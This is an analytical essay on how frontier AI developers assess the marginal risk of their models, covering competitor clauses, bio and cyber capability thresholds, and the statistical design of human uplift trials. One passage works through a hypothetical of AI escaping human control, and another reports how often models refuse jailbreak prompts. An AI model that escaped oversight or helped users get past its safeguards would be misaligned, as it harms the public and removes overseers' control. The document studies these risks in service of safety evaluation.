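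Two models can also add more risk together than the sum of what each adds alone. Suppose an attack succeeds 10% of the time without AI, 12% with either model and 30% with both, because one is good at planning and the other at writing code. A current-tools baseline attributes two points of the increase to the first model released and 18 to the second, even though the two contribute equally. The first developer's assessment was correct when it was made, but later models can make it out of date, so assessors need to repeat their work when other models appear.

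### Whether to count other AI models

The best reason to use a current-tools baseline is that it measures what a decision would change. If attackers can already download a model that gives them a 20% chance of success, withholding another that gives them the same chance protects nobody and deprives legitimate users of the second model. The argument is strongest when the existing model has open weights. A closed model is a less reliable baseline because its developer might later add safeguards or withdraw it.

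Developers also argue that the world could become less safe if one of them holds to a fixed standard while the others do not. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) considers a case, which it says has not yet arisen, in which one developer pauses to put safety measures in place and others continue without strong protections. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. An AI company has an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but outsiders also find the problem real. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit in London, is one example.

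The critic who wants developers to coordinate thinks that this reasoning excuses recklessness. The critic imagines a laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1% chance each month of causing a pandemic, and argues that a second laboratory with equally poor security wouldn't make the first one's conduct acceptable. That seems right, but a marginal-risk assessment would lead to the same conclusion. If the laboratories' accidents are independent, the chance that at least one causes a pandemic is 1.99% a month, so the second laboratory adds nearly a full percentage point. The example would be harder to judge if the two laboratories were like duplicate models, so that closing one would leave the danger unchanged.

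A commenter illustrated a related point with a scenario in which AI escapes human control. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and the first to succeed has only a 10% chance of having made it safe. The probability that at least one succeeds is 99.2%, so the risk of catastrophe is 90% of that, or 89.28%. With two developers, the risk would be 86.4%, so the third adds only 2.88 percentage points, much less than a third of the total. The critic agreed that the earlier estimate, which divided the total risk by the number of developers, was too crude, but replied that this method is more accurate when the risk is small.

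I think this exchange strengthens the critic's main objection, though it weakens the estimate. Each developer in the example could say that stopping alone would hardly help, yet if all three stopped, the risk would fall by 89 points. The commenter called the scenario terrible and accepted that calculating each developer's share ignores the possibility of coordination. Another commenter doubted that anyone justifies building advanced AI by its marginal risk, since developers believe their own participation improves the odds of a good outcome. The critic replied that the objection was to how institutions use the concept, not to any person's motives.

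Koessler and colleagues raise the further difficulty of whether the baseline should include models that competitors are expected to release. If the baseline includes these models, every company can justify a reckless release by predicting that others will be reckless, and the predictions may come true because companies act on them. It seems safer to include only models that attackers can already use. A developer whose model is ahead of all others then has to account for the whole increase in risk, even if competitors are likely to catch up within months.

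Assessors can use more than one baseline. In the first table, a developer could report two points over current tools and 14 points over 2023. The smaller figure is relevant to whether withholding this model would help, and the larger to whether governments should restrict all such models. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind the risk and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. The last is the hardest to follow because no developer controls the combined risk.

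### Competitor clauses

Some companies' policies allow them to weaken their safeguards if a competitor's are weaker. These clauses became broader over time. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. From October 2024, it could do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI's first policy had no such clause, but the company added one in April 2025. Google DeepMind added one in February 2025 and removed part of it that September. It still allowed weaker security for a model that was no more capable than public models with weaker security.

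The other three policies in the October 2025 review by Williams and colleagues were less explicit. Williams and colleagues noted Meta's definition of a critical model and found that Microsoft measured what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models. Amazon compared its models with public research and existing tools, which might include other AI models. Only Anthropic and OpenAI gave reasons for using competitors as a baseline.

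A company that wants to use such a clause responsibly has to establish three things, according to Williams and colleagues:

1. *The other model has crossed a capability threshold.* This is hard to determine even for a company's own model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards before it had established whether the model needed them. Competitors' public statements may be incomplete or exaggerated.
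2. *The other model lacks equivalent safeguards.* Companies keep some safeguards secret, and different techniques can give equal protection.
3. *Weakening one's own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk.* The company has to decide what "meaningfully" means and predict how attackers would respond.

If a company had an 80% chance of being right at each of these three steps, and the errors were independent, it would be right about all three only about half the time. The errors are also likely to favour the company, because it saves money and time if it concludes that it can relax.

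Removing a model's safeguards leaves the total risk of misuse unchanged only if attackers know about the competitor's unguarded model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 attackers. Forty use an obscure model without safeguards and succeed 40% of the time, while the other sixty know only a famous model, whose safeguards limit their success rate to 10%. In total, 22 attackers succeed. If the famous model's developer removes the safeguards because an equally capable unguarded model already exists, all 100 attackers succeed 40% of the time, and the total rises to 40 even though the developer was right about the other model.

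Even perfect assessments could lead to a "race to the bottom", since the least responsible company would set the standard for the rest. By contrast, a principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* includes several conditions meant to prevent such a race. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the situation has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. The last condition stops OpenAI from becoming the worst company, but if every developer adopted it, they could all end up only slightly better than the worst.

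OpenAI's clause is part of its Preparedness Framework, which the company described as still the foundation of its approach when it published a separate framework for legal compliance in May (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic has replaced its clause. Williams and Freund explain that under the old policy, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors had weaker ones. Since February 2026, it has started from less strict ones and promised stronger measures only if other companies adopt them or if it has a clear lead. It did not weaken the safeguards already in place, and it committed to maintaining those against chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors do. As of December 2, 2026, Anthropic listed the July 2026 version of this policy as current.

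The new policy also regulates how Anthropic may use marginal risk as a justification. If Anthropic finds that the industry-wide risk from systems like its own is high, and justifies going ahead partly by its small share of that risk, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. If this argument is a major factor in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if their marginal risk is limited.

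Williams and Freund prefer this to keeping a promise to pause and then invoking the old clause, which would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Anthropic still has that incentive, because a low estimate helps to justify a release, but it now has to make the argument in public. Anthropic's definition of marginal risk analysis refers to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Anthropic may be unable to prevent those risks alone, but governments could prevent some of them by regulating every developer.

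## Which costs AI companies' risk thresholds count

A developer's safety policy names the model capabilities that require further assessment or added safeguards. These capability thresholds are often only a sentence long, and their wording determines which savings to an attacker the company has to consider.

Anthropic's former CBRN-3 threshold, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, is an unusually explicit example. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) gives its wording as of May 2025. A model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly assist" people with a basic science or engineering background in obtaining, producing or deploying such a weapon. Assessors compared what attackers could achieve with full access to the model to what they could achieve using the online resources available in 2023. They assumed that the attackers had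 funding and up to a year, but started without specialised expertise.

These assumptions remove most costs from the comparison. An AI that cut the price of an attack from $100,000 to $10,000 would not count, because the assessor already assumes the attackers have the money. Nor would an AI that cut the work from ten months to two, because ten months is already within the one-year limit. Assuming "full access" also excludes the work of getting past the model's safeguards. Skill is almost the only cost left to measure. Time still matters near the limit, since an AI that shortened an 18-month project to 11 months would let the attackers finish within the year.

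Assessors have a good reason to assume that the imagined attackers have enough money and time: if the attackers fail because they run out of money, the assessor learns little about whether the model can replace an expert. But the threshold then leaves out people who were held back by a lack of money, like the attacker with $50,000 in the earlier example.

### Biological thresholds at six companies

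The Forum sees an emerging consensus among its member companies, and it summarizes the main question as whether a model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. The table breaks down each company's wording. For Microsoft, it shows the highest of three levels, and for Anthropic and OpenAI, it shows the threshold for known weapons.

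| Company and date of wording | Threat actor | Resources granted | Cost counted | Baseline | Result required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, May 2025 | Someone who is not a subject-matter expert | None stated | Skill | Other publicly available research or tools | Reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | None stated (in May 2025, funding and up to a year) | Skill | None stated (in May 2025, online resources of 2023) | Create or obtain, and deploy, a chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage |
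| Google DeepMind, May 2025 | Low-resourced actor | None stated | Any cost that limits such an actor | None stated | Substantially greater ability to cause a mass casualty event |
| Meta, May 2025 | Small cells with low or moderate skill | None stated | Skill, including laboratory skill | Currently available research or tools | Succeed at complex chemical and biological work |
| Microsoft, May 2025 | Low-skilled actor, or an expert | None stated | Any "barriers" for the low-skilled actor; quality of the weapon for the expert | Available tools, including open-weight models | Develop and deliver a known threat, or develop a highly dangerous new one |
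| OpenAI, April 2025, repeated May 2026 | "Novice" with a basic relevant technical background | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | Skill | Tools of 2021 | Create a known biological or chemical threat |

Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft may have changed their wording since May 2025. Microsoft's baseline in the table comes from the October 2025 review by Williams and colleagues.

The companies agree less than the Forum's summary suggests. Google DeepMind describes the attacker's resources but not their expertise. Suppose a trained biologist with little money could use an AI to finish a dangerous project in two months instead of eight, at a quarter of the price. The Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI thresholds in the table would not count this, because the biologist already has the skill. Google DeepMind's threshold could count it, and so could Microsoft's medium level, which covers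 some assistance to an existing expert in developing a known threat.

The Frontier Model Forum also describes the consensus as covering reductions in "the expertise, resources, or time" that low-skilled attackers need. That is broader than CBRN-3, which assumed attackers already had two of the three.

The companies' thresholds also require different results. A model that enabled a novice to grow a pathogen but not to spread it could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Amazon's, which requires both production and deployment. Amazon also specifies expert-level, interactive instruction, so its threshold arguably wouldn't cover an AI agent that ordered the materials and ran the equipment itself. One of Meta's scenarios requires attackers to "consistently execute" laboratory protocols, which no written test of a model can show directly.

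None of the six wordings covers how attackers get into a laboratory. The Forum acknowledges that information alone may not give attackers laboratory access or dangerous materials. It recommends using the consensus threshold mainly to decide when to assess further or add safeguards.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) does consider price, but at an earlier step, when the company decides which dangers to track. A danger must meet five criteria, one of which is that it is "net new", meaning that the outcome could not have been achieved at that scale, by that kind of attacker or for that cost with existing tools (such as those of 2021) and no frontier AI. A large fall in the price of an attack could therefore put a danger on OpenAI's list, but it could not by itself push a model over the biological threshold, which concerns only what novices become able to make. OpenAI's tests are somewhat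 broader than that threshold and include whether a model can order precursor materials online.

### Anthropic's thresholds since the 2026 rewrite

Anthropic rewrote its whole policy in version 3.0 in February 2026, and the wording in the table is from version 3.4, which took effect in July. Anthropic no longer specifies funding, a year or a 2023 baseline for known weapons. Assessors must now choose these assumptions themselves, so two of them could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence and both comply with the policy. Other changes narrow the threshold. It now excludes radiological and nuclear weapons, and the weapon must have serious potential for catastrophic damage. The attackers must also create or obtain the weapon *and* deploy it, where the old wording had "or".

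The threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons is much more specific. It applies to AI that can replace the scarce human expertise that Anthropic considers the main barrier to developing such weapons, where their consequences would be at least comparable to those of COVID-19. The imagined attacker is a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. If the team had only the best AI models of 2023, it would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

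Anthropic has in effect identified a constraint that limits the attacker and assumed that the attacker already has nearly everything else. This fits the earlier point that money often cannot buy an expert's help with such a plot.

The earlier threshold for advanced weapons, CBRN-4, counted more kinds of help. Anthropic added it in March 2025 for models that could substantially improve the weapons development of moderately resourced state programmes, including by accelerating existing processes. Under the current wording, a model that halves a programme's schedule does not meet the threshold unless it also replaces the scarce specialists. If a lack of expertise stops most such programmes, the narrower wording leaves out little risk. But a state that already employs the specialists would gain mainly speed, which the threshold no longer counts. Anthropic revised the wording again in May 2026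 to match more closely the threat it was concerned about.

### Cyber thresholds

Anterola and colleagues compare the cyber thresholds of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The table breaks them down in the same way.

| Company and date of wording | Threat actor | Resources granted | Cost counted | Baseline | Result required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No threshold | – | – | – | – |
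| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | None stated | None stated | Any cost, if lowering it adds to harm | Attackers without generative AI | Additional expected harm at severe scale |
| OpenAI, High, April 2025 | None stated | None stated | Human labour and other limits on scale | None stated | Remove bottlenecks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets |
| OpenAI, Critical, April 2025 | None stated | Tools for the model | Human labour and skill | None stated | Exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or carry out new kinds of attack from only a high-level goal |

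Anthropic once wrote in its policy that the cyber capability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks might need a threshold, but that the exact threshold was not yet clear. Version 3.0 dropped the category without settling what the threshold should be. Anthropic still tests for cyber capabilities, but Anterola and colleagues point out that no commitment in the policy requires safeguards if the results are bad.

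Anterola and colleagues note that a model can meet OpenAI's High threshold, which concerns what the model can do, without meeting Google DeepMind's, which concerns how much harm would follow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals without AI attack 10,000 small companies a year, succeed 5% of the time and do $100,000 of damage per success, for an expected harm of $50 million a year. A model then automates the whole attack, so criminals make 100,000 attempts a year with the same success rate, and the expected harm rises to $500 million. The model meets OpenAI's High threshold because it has removed a bottleneck to scaling. It would not meet Google DeepMind's if "severe scale" meant an extra $1 billion a year. If each success did $1 million of damage, the same automation would add $4.5 billion a year and the model would meet both thresholds.

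Conversely, suppose that expert teams attack power grids four times a year, and that each successful attack does $5 billion of damage. A model that raised their chance of success from 5% to 20% by giving better advice would add $3 billion of expected harm a year without automating anything. It would probably meet Google DeepMind's threshold but not OpenAI's.

Google DeepMind's wording is closer to what the public cares about, but applying it requires predicting how many attackers will use the model and what they will do with it. A laboratory test can provide much of the evidence needed to decide whether a model meets OpenAI's threshold.

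The phrase "existing bottlenecks" implies a baseline, but OpenAI does not specify its date. If another company's model has already automated an attack, a literal reader could argue that a second model that does the same removes no existing bottleneck. This is the duplicate-model problem again, although OpenAI's examples of automation suggest that OpenAI would count the second model too.

OpenAI also has two versions of the High threshold. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the legal-compliance document of May 2026, repeats the wording about bottlenecks but adds that the model must give "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". The original names no threat actor, so a model that helped only a large intelligence agency to scale its operations could meet the original threshold but not the second.

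### Astra and the Critical threshold

Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at the Critical level for cyber. On August 7, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out capabilities at that level. It designated Astra Critical on September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), and released the model two days later.

The evidence came from automated tests and expert-led assessments. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a newer version of the test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages. Astra succeeded much more often than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol while writing far less text, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In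 the expert-led assessments, Astra built an attack that took control of a computer when a hardened browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

These results are impressive, but they don't exactly match the demanding threshold. The threshold requires exploits for "many" hardened critical systems, while the expert-led examples involve one browser and one operating system. It also requires the model to work "without human intervention", which OpenAI paraphrases more loosely as without a person guiding each step. OpenAI did not report how much the experts guided the model. Its conclusion that Astra meets the threshold therefore rests partly on judgment, which the Preparedness Framework allows.

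The threshold includes no comparison, so the designation does not measure marginal risk. Astra did better than Sol, OpenAI's previous model, but OpenAI did not report how long human experts would need for the same attacks, what they would charge, or whether a competitor's model could carry them out. The Framework describes Critical capabilities in general as creating a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent", which implies some comparison with the past, but neither of the two cyber conditions includes that comparison.

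The lack of a comparison is an advantage when deciding on safeguards, because Astra would have met the threshold even if another company had released an equally capable model a week earlier. The designation is much less useful for deciding whether to withhold the model, because that decision requires comparing the model with currently available tools.

The threshold also leaves out the attacker's cost of getting past safeguards. OpenAI tests for dangerous capabilities using a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons. In separate tests of prompts designed to defeat the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help and Sol refused 59%. If the attempts were independent, an attacker would need on average about 12 requests per answer from Astra and about 2.4 from Sol. Real attempts aren't independent, since a trick that works once may work repeatedly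 until OpenAI fixes it. Safeguards can therefore raise an attacker's costs considerably without changing the model's level.

OpenAI had expected to update the Framework before any model reached Critical, but it judged Astra by the April 2025 wording. On August 18, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the Framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment. That post contains no new thresholds. By late September, OpenAI was still working on a framework for documenting safety before training continues, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

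### Persuasion and manipulation

OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The Framework covers only severe harm, which for OpenAI means that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars, and the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not fit these criteria and that many of the problems it raises need society-wide solutions. The company still forbids using its products for political manipulation and investigates influence campaigns. But an AI that made such campaigns a hundred times cheaper would not cross any threshold in the Framework.

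OpenAI brought back manipulation, including influence operations and election interference, as a risk category in its legal-compliance framework of May 2026. The framework also sets a much lower threshold for harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. But OpenAI sets no levels for manipulation and doesn't estimate its probability or severity, though it does so for the other categories. It calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

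This argument has some merit, because a campaign's success depends on accounts and audiences that a test of the model alone would miss. However, monitoring detects a campaign only after it has begun, and only while the attacker uses the company's own service.

Anthropic's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but not persuasion. The policy that sets them covers only catastrophic risks, such as threats to human existence or a fundamental destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic deals with other concerns through its usage policy and its research on social effects. A persuasion campaign that swung one election would probably not qualify as catastrophic, however little it cost.

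### How much help is "significant"?

The Frontier Model Forum rightly observes that developers have to judge for themselves what counts as "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help under their biological thresholds. It says all the thresholds use these words, although the wording it quotes from Meta refers instead to "sufficient" capabilities. This judgement matters because companies could reach opposite conclusions from the same result. If AI raised novices' success rate from 4% to 8%, one company could call the help significant because the success rate had doubled, while another could call it insignificant because the failure rate had only fallen from 96% to 92%.

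Statistical significance isn't enough to judge how much an AI helps, because it also depends on the number of people in the trial. A trial with 150 people would probably miss an increase from 4% to 8%, while a trial with 2,000 would probably detect it, even though the AI helps by the same amount in both.

Companies have been more precise about the danger of AI speeding up AI research. One of Anthropic's conditions is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. One of OpenAI's is that a generational improvement in its models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Numbers are easier to set here because companies have records of their own costs and progress, while nobody has comparable records for novices making weapons. Companies could still define "significant" for a substitute task, such as the laboratory work in the trial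 by Hong and colleagues.

Defining "significant" help is especially important when a company acts on uncertainty. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because the company could not rule it out. Whether an assessor can rule out significant help depends on how much help counts as significant. For example, the biology trial was small enough that its result is compatible with a true benefit of up to about seven percentage points. That result would rule out significant help from mid-2025 models on those tasks if "significant" meant ten points, but not if it meant five.

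## Designing a test that measures the chosen cost

Evaluators have two ways to measure how much an AI helps people. A fixed-budget test gives every participant the same time or money and compares what they achieve. A fixed-goal test sets one result and compares how much time or money participants need to reach it. Even when both tests are sound, they can give different estimates of how much the AI helps the same people.

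Suppose ten people attempt a task without AI, ten others attempt it with AI, and everyone has to stop after 40 hours. The table gives invented finishing times. Ten people per group is far too few for a real trial, so imagine that each person represents a tenth of a large group.

| Group | Hours to finish |
|---|---|
| Without AI | 10, 14, 16, 18, 20, 24, 30, 36; two people unfinished at 40 |
| With AI | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10, 16, 24; two people unfinished at 40 |

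An evaluator could report any of the following results. The first two come from fixed-budget tests and the last from a fixed-goal test.

| Measure | Without AI | With AI | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share finished within 40 hours | 80% | 80% | No uplift |
| Share finished within 10 hours | 10% | 60% | Sixfold uplift |
| Median time, by which half have finished | 20 hours | 8 hours | 2.5 times as fast |

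Other time limits would change the result again. With an eight-hour limit, 50% of the group with AI would finish and nobody without AI would, so the ratio would be infinite. With a three-hour limit, nobody in either group would finish.

The right measure depends on the attacker. Someone who has to exploit a software flaw before the owner patches it tomorrow is like the participants with ten hours, while a plotter without a deadline is more like those with 40. For a criminal who can start again after a failure, the number of hours per success is more informative. With the 40-hour limit, the control group spent 248 hours on eight successes, or 31 hours per success, and the AI group spent 20 hours per success. If everyone gave up after ten hours, the control group would spend 100 hours per success and the AI group about 13.

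*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) argues that uplift should be defined from an explicit threat model, which describes the attacker, their motives and their resources. For an unskilled person working alone to cause a public disturbance, uplift might mean completing a procedure within a set time, with poor supplies and no new equipment. For someone who wants to harm particular people, it might mean the quantity of a substance they can make, which a trial could measure with a harmless substitute.

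Their own pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US illustrates how a budget changes the result. They asked ten employees without laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin, which takes about three days. Five had only the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model. On the first attempt, one person in the internet group and three in the AI group completed all the steps. After a second attempt, the totals were three and four, so the uplift shrank from threefold to 1.3-fold. Both differences could easily be chance. If AI made no difference, a first-attempt result at least this favourable to AI would still occur about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped people who got stuck, which may have raised the success rates.

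### Participants who never finish

A fixed-goal test would ideally run until everyone reached the goal, but trials end and people drop out. If a participant stops at 40 hours without reaching the goal, the evaluator records 40 hours as a *censored* time, meaning that the participant would have needed longer but the evaluator doesn't know how much longer.

Averaging only the times of people who finished can make a helpful AI seem to slow people down. In the invented trial, those who finished with AI took ten hours on average. Suppose the AI had also helped the last two people in its group to finish, at 39 and 40 hours. The average among finishers would rise to 15.9 hours, so people using the AI would seem slower because it had helped more of them finish.

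A survival curve avoids this by showing what share of the group has not yet finished at each moment. The median is the time when the curve falls to 50%, so it does not depend on how long the slowest people would have taken. But there is no median if fewer than half the group finish, as happened with the core virus-making sequence in the trial by Hong and colleagues.

The Kaplan–Meier method, the usual way to draw the curve, also uses the data collected on participants before they drop out. Suppose one of ten participants finishes at hour 10, so 90% are unfinished. Two then drop out, leaving seven. When one of the seven finishes at hour 14, the method multiplies 90% by six-sevenths, which gives 77% unfinished. Counting the dropouts as failures would give 80%, and removing them from the data would give 75%.

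The method assumes that dropouts would have done about as well as those who stayed. This is doubtful if people leave because they are failing, and it biases the comparison if AI affects who leaves. In the biology trial, 25 of the 153 participants left early or missed too many sessions. Hong and colleagues counted these 25 as failures in their main analysis. Excluding them lowered the *p*-value for growing cells from 0.059 to 0.025, below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

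Another useful summary is the restricted mean time, which is the average time people spend on the task, counting anyone who hasn't finished by a chosen limit at that limit. In the invented trial, it is 24.8 hours without AI and 16.0 with it, a saving of 8.8 hours. With a ten-hour limit, the saving would be only two hours. A shorter limit makes the AI look less important if the evaluator compares hours, but more important if they compare success rates. The six-day saving Hong and colleagues found for growing cells is a difference in restricted means, so it reflects both more people succeeding and people succeeding sooner.

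### Tasks that are too hard or too easy

If everyone or no one succeeds at a task, comparing success rates cannot detect any help from AI. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend a task that very few or no people in the control group can complete. They thought their own task was too easy and suggested making such tasks harder with time limits, missing supplies or mislabelled samples.

This advice works only if people with AI can overcome the added difficulty. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, few people in either group finished the core sequence, so the researchers learned little from the completion rates. An added obstacle can also exaggerate the effect, much as the ten-hour limit did. A time limit is reasonable if the attacker would have a deadline, but mislabelled samples are harder to justify unless the threat model includes an unreliable supplier.

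*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring uplift as performance with AI divided by performance without it. If people can't do the task at all without AI, the ratio is infinite, and the paper would treat this as a sign that the model deserves the closest scrutiny. That makes sense if the true success rate without AI is zero, but a trial can't establish that it is. If none of 75 people succeed without AI, the true rate could still be as high as about 4%. A single success in the AI group, which may be luck, would then make the ratio infinite.

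When few people finish a task, evaluators can still compare groups by giving partial credit. Hong and colleagues followed participants through 22 steps, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. Romero-Severson and colleagues would divide the task into segments and let people attempt each one even if they failed the previous one, to show which parts AI helps with. Otherwise, only people who passed the early segments would attempt the later ones, and those who passed with AI may differ from those who passed without it.

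Some tests avoid the problem of completion by having no fixed endpoint. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 40 people eight hours each to find weaknesses in a computer network, and awarded one to eight points per finding according to its severity. Participants can always add to their total, but the total depends on how points are assigned. On this scale, four minor weaknesses score the same as complete control of a machine, though they would be worth less to an attacker who needs that control.

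Partial credit measures progress, but an unfinished weapon harms nobody. Partial credit is most relevant to attackers who could keep working past the trial's time limit or get help with the remaining steps. A test should therefore also report whether participants completed the task.

Evaluators can also record results throughout a trial instead of only at the end. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people up to 13 hours for computer-based biology problems and collected their best answers at regular intervals. One trial can then provide results for many time limits. These won't exactly match the results of separate trials for each limit, because someone who expects to have 13 hours may not hurry during the first two.

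### Who takes part and what they may use

Studies differ in whom they count as novices. Hong and colleagues accepted adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, and half of their participants came from biological fields. Zhang and colleagues recruited 47 people from science and engineering who could program, and ten from fields such as English and philosophy. A philosopher counts as a novice in that study but lacks the "basic relevant technical background" specified in OpenAI's biological threshold. It is not obvious which kind of novice would gain more from AI, because someone who knows less has more to learn from it but is also less likely to notice its mistakes.

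The control group's tools determine the baseline. Hong and colleagues blocked AI models and AI search summaries for their control group, so they compared AI with the internet without AI, not with everything an attacker can use today. They also blocked email and messaging, and let participants read forums but not post questions. If a real attacker would ask strangers for advice, the measured benefit of AI includes some help that people would have provided.

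It is also hard to keep AI out of a control group. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations, participants may use AI tools after hours, learn from people in the other group, or read AI-written text on ordinary websites. Suppose a fifth of the control group in the invented trial secretly used the AI. The group's success rate within ten hours would rise from 10% to 20%, and the sixfold uplift would look threefold. In the biology trial, only four of the 76 people in the control group admitted to occasional AI use.

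Taking AI away from people who depend on it causes the opposite error, because they may do worse than people did before AI existed. The forum post *Cyborg evals* quotes a report by the evaluator METR that 30% to 50% of the software developers in one study held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The post proposes comparing people who use current AI with people who use the next generation, which amounts to a current-tools baseline.

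Participants also need to know how to use the AI. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training before assigning them to groups, yet 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to analyse. An evaluator interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected a complete beginner with AI to gain little at first, but perhaps much more after six months of learning to use it. Another complained that studies often confuse how well people use AI now with how well they might use the same model in a few years. Future skill is more relevant to releasing model weights, because attackers will have years to learn.

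Testing the AI alone, which Vaccaro and colleagues recommend as a third condition, can show how much of its ability users are missing. Zhang and colleagues found that AI models often did better alone than novices did with their help. In such cases, the measured uplift could rise without any improvement in the model if people learned when to defer to it. An AI can also do worse alone than people do with its help. Yu and colleagues ran their AI alone under the same eight-hour limit, and it failed to get into any of the network's internal machines.

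Whether to test a model with its safeguards on depends on the decision the test will inform. Testing with safeguards on is more useful for deciding whether a company's service is safe enough. Testing with them off is more relevant for an open-weight model, because users can remove them. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so their results are closer to what the models could do for someone who had got around the safeguards. Zhang and colleagues left safeguards on, and about 90% of participants with AI did not indicate any difficulty getting past them.

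The model may also change during the study. Hong and colleagues gave participants GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so they measured the effect of the best models available that summer, not of any one model. Changes are harder to account for when the company does not announce them. One evaluator told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing more requests after an update and that the earlier version was no longer available.

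### How many people a trial needs

A trial's power is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Suppose *n* people in each group attempt a task, and their true success rates are *p*₁ without AI and *p*₂ with it. The standard error of the difference between the measured rates is

√([*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *n*).

By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of finding an effect that isn't there and want 80% power. A test meets this standard if the true difference is at least about 2.8 standard errors.

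A trial might have 75 people in each group, roughly the size of the biology trial, and a 5% success rate without AI. If AI raises the rate to 20%, the standard error is √((0.0475 + 0.16)/75), or about 5.3 percentage points. Multiplying this by 2.8 gives about 15 points, the difference between 5% and 20%, so the smallest increase the trial can reliably detect is about fourfold. Detecting a doubling, from 5% to 10%, would take about 430 people in each group.

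Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They had estimated the chance of success at each of three tasks and combined the estimates, a method that magnifies small errors. After the trial, they calculated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Researchers disagree about which error a trial should guard against. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance level of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, because false positives can set bad precedents in a young field. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. They would keep the 0.05 level but require 95% power. The table applies both standards to a 5% success rate without AI. *Principles and Guidelines* gives no general figure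 for power, so the last row uses the conventional 80%.

| Standard | Smallest success rate with AI that 75 people per group can detect | People per group needed to detect a rise from 5% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional: 0.05 level, 80% power | 20% | 430 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues: 0.05 level, 95% power | 25% | 715 |
| *Principles and Guidelines*: 0.005 level, 80% power | 26% | 730 |

Both standards need many more people than the conventional one, but they differ when a trial can't recruit that many. With 75 people in each group, a stricter significance level makes the trial more likely to miss a real effect. This seems acceptable for a claim that AI makes office workers more productive, since waiting for a larger study does little harm. For a decision to release a model, Vaccaro and colleagues' priority seems better, although a false alarm also does harm if it keeps a useful model from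 the public.

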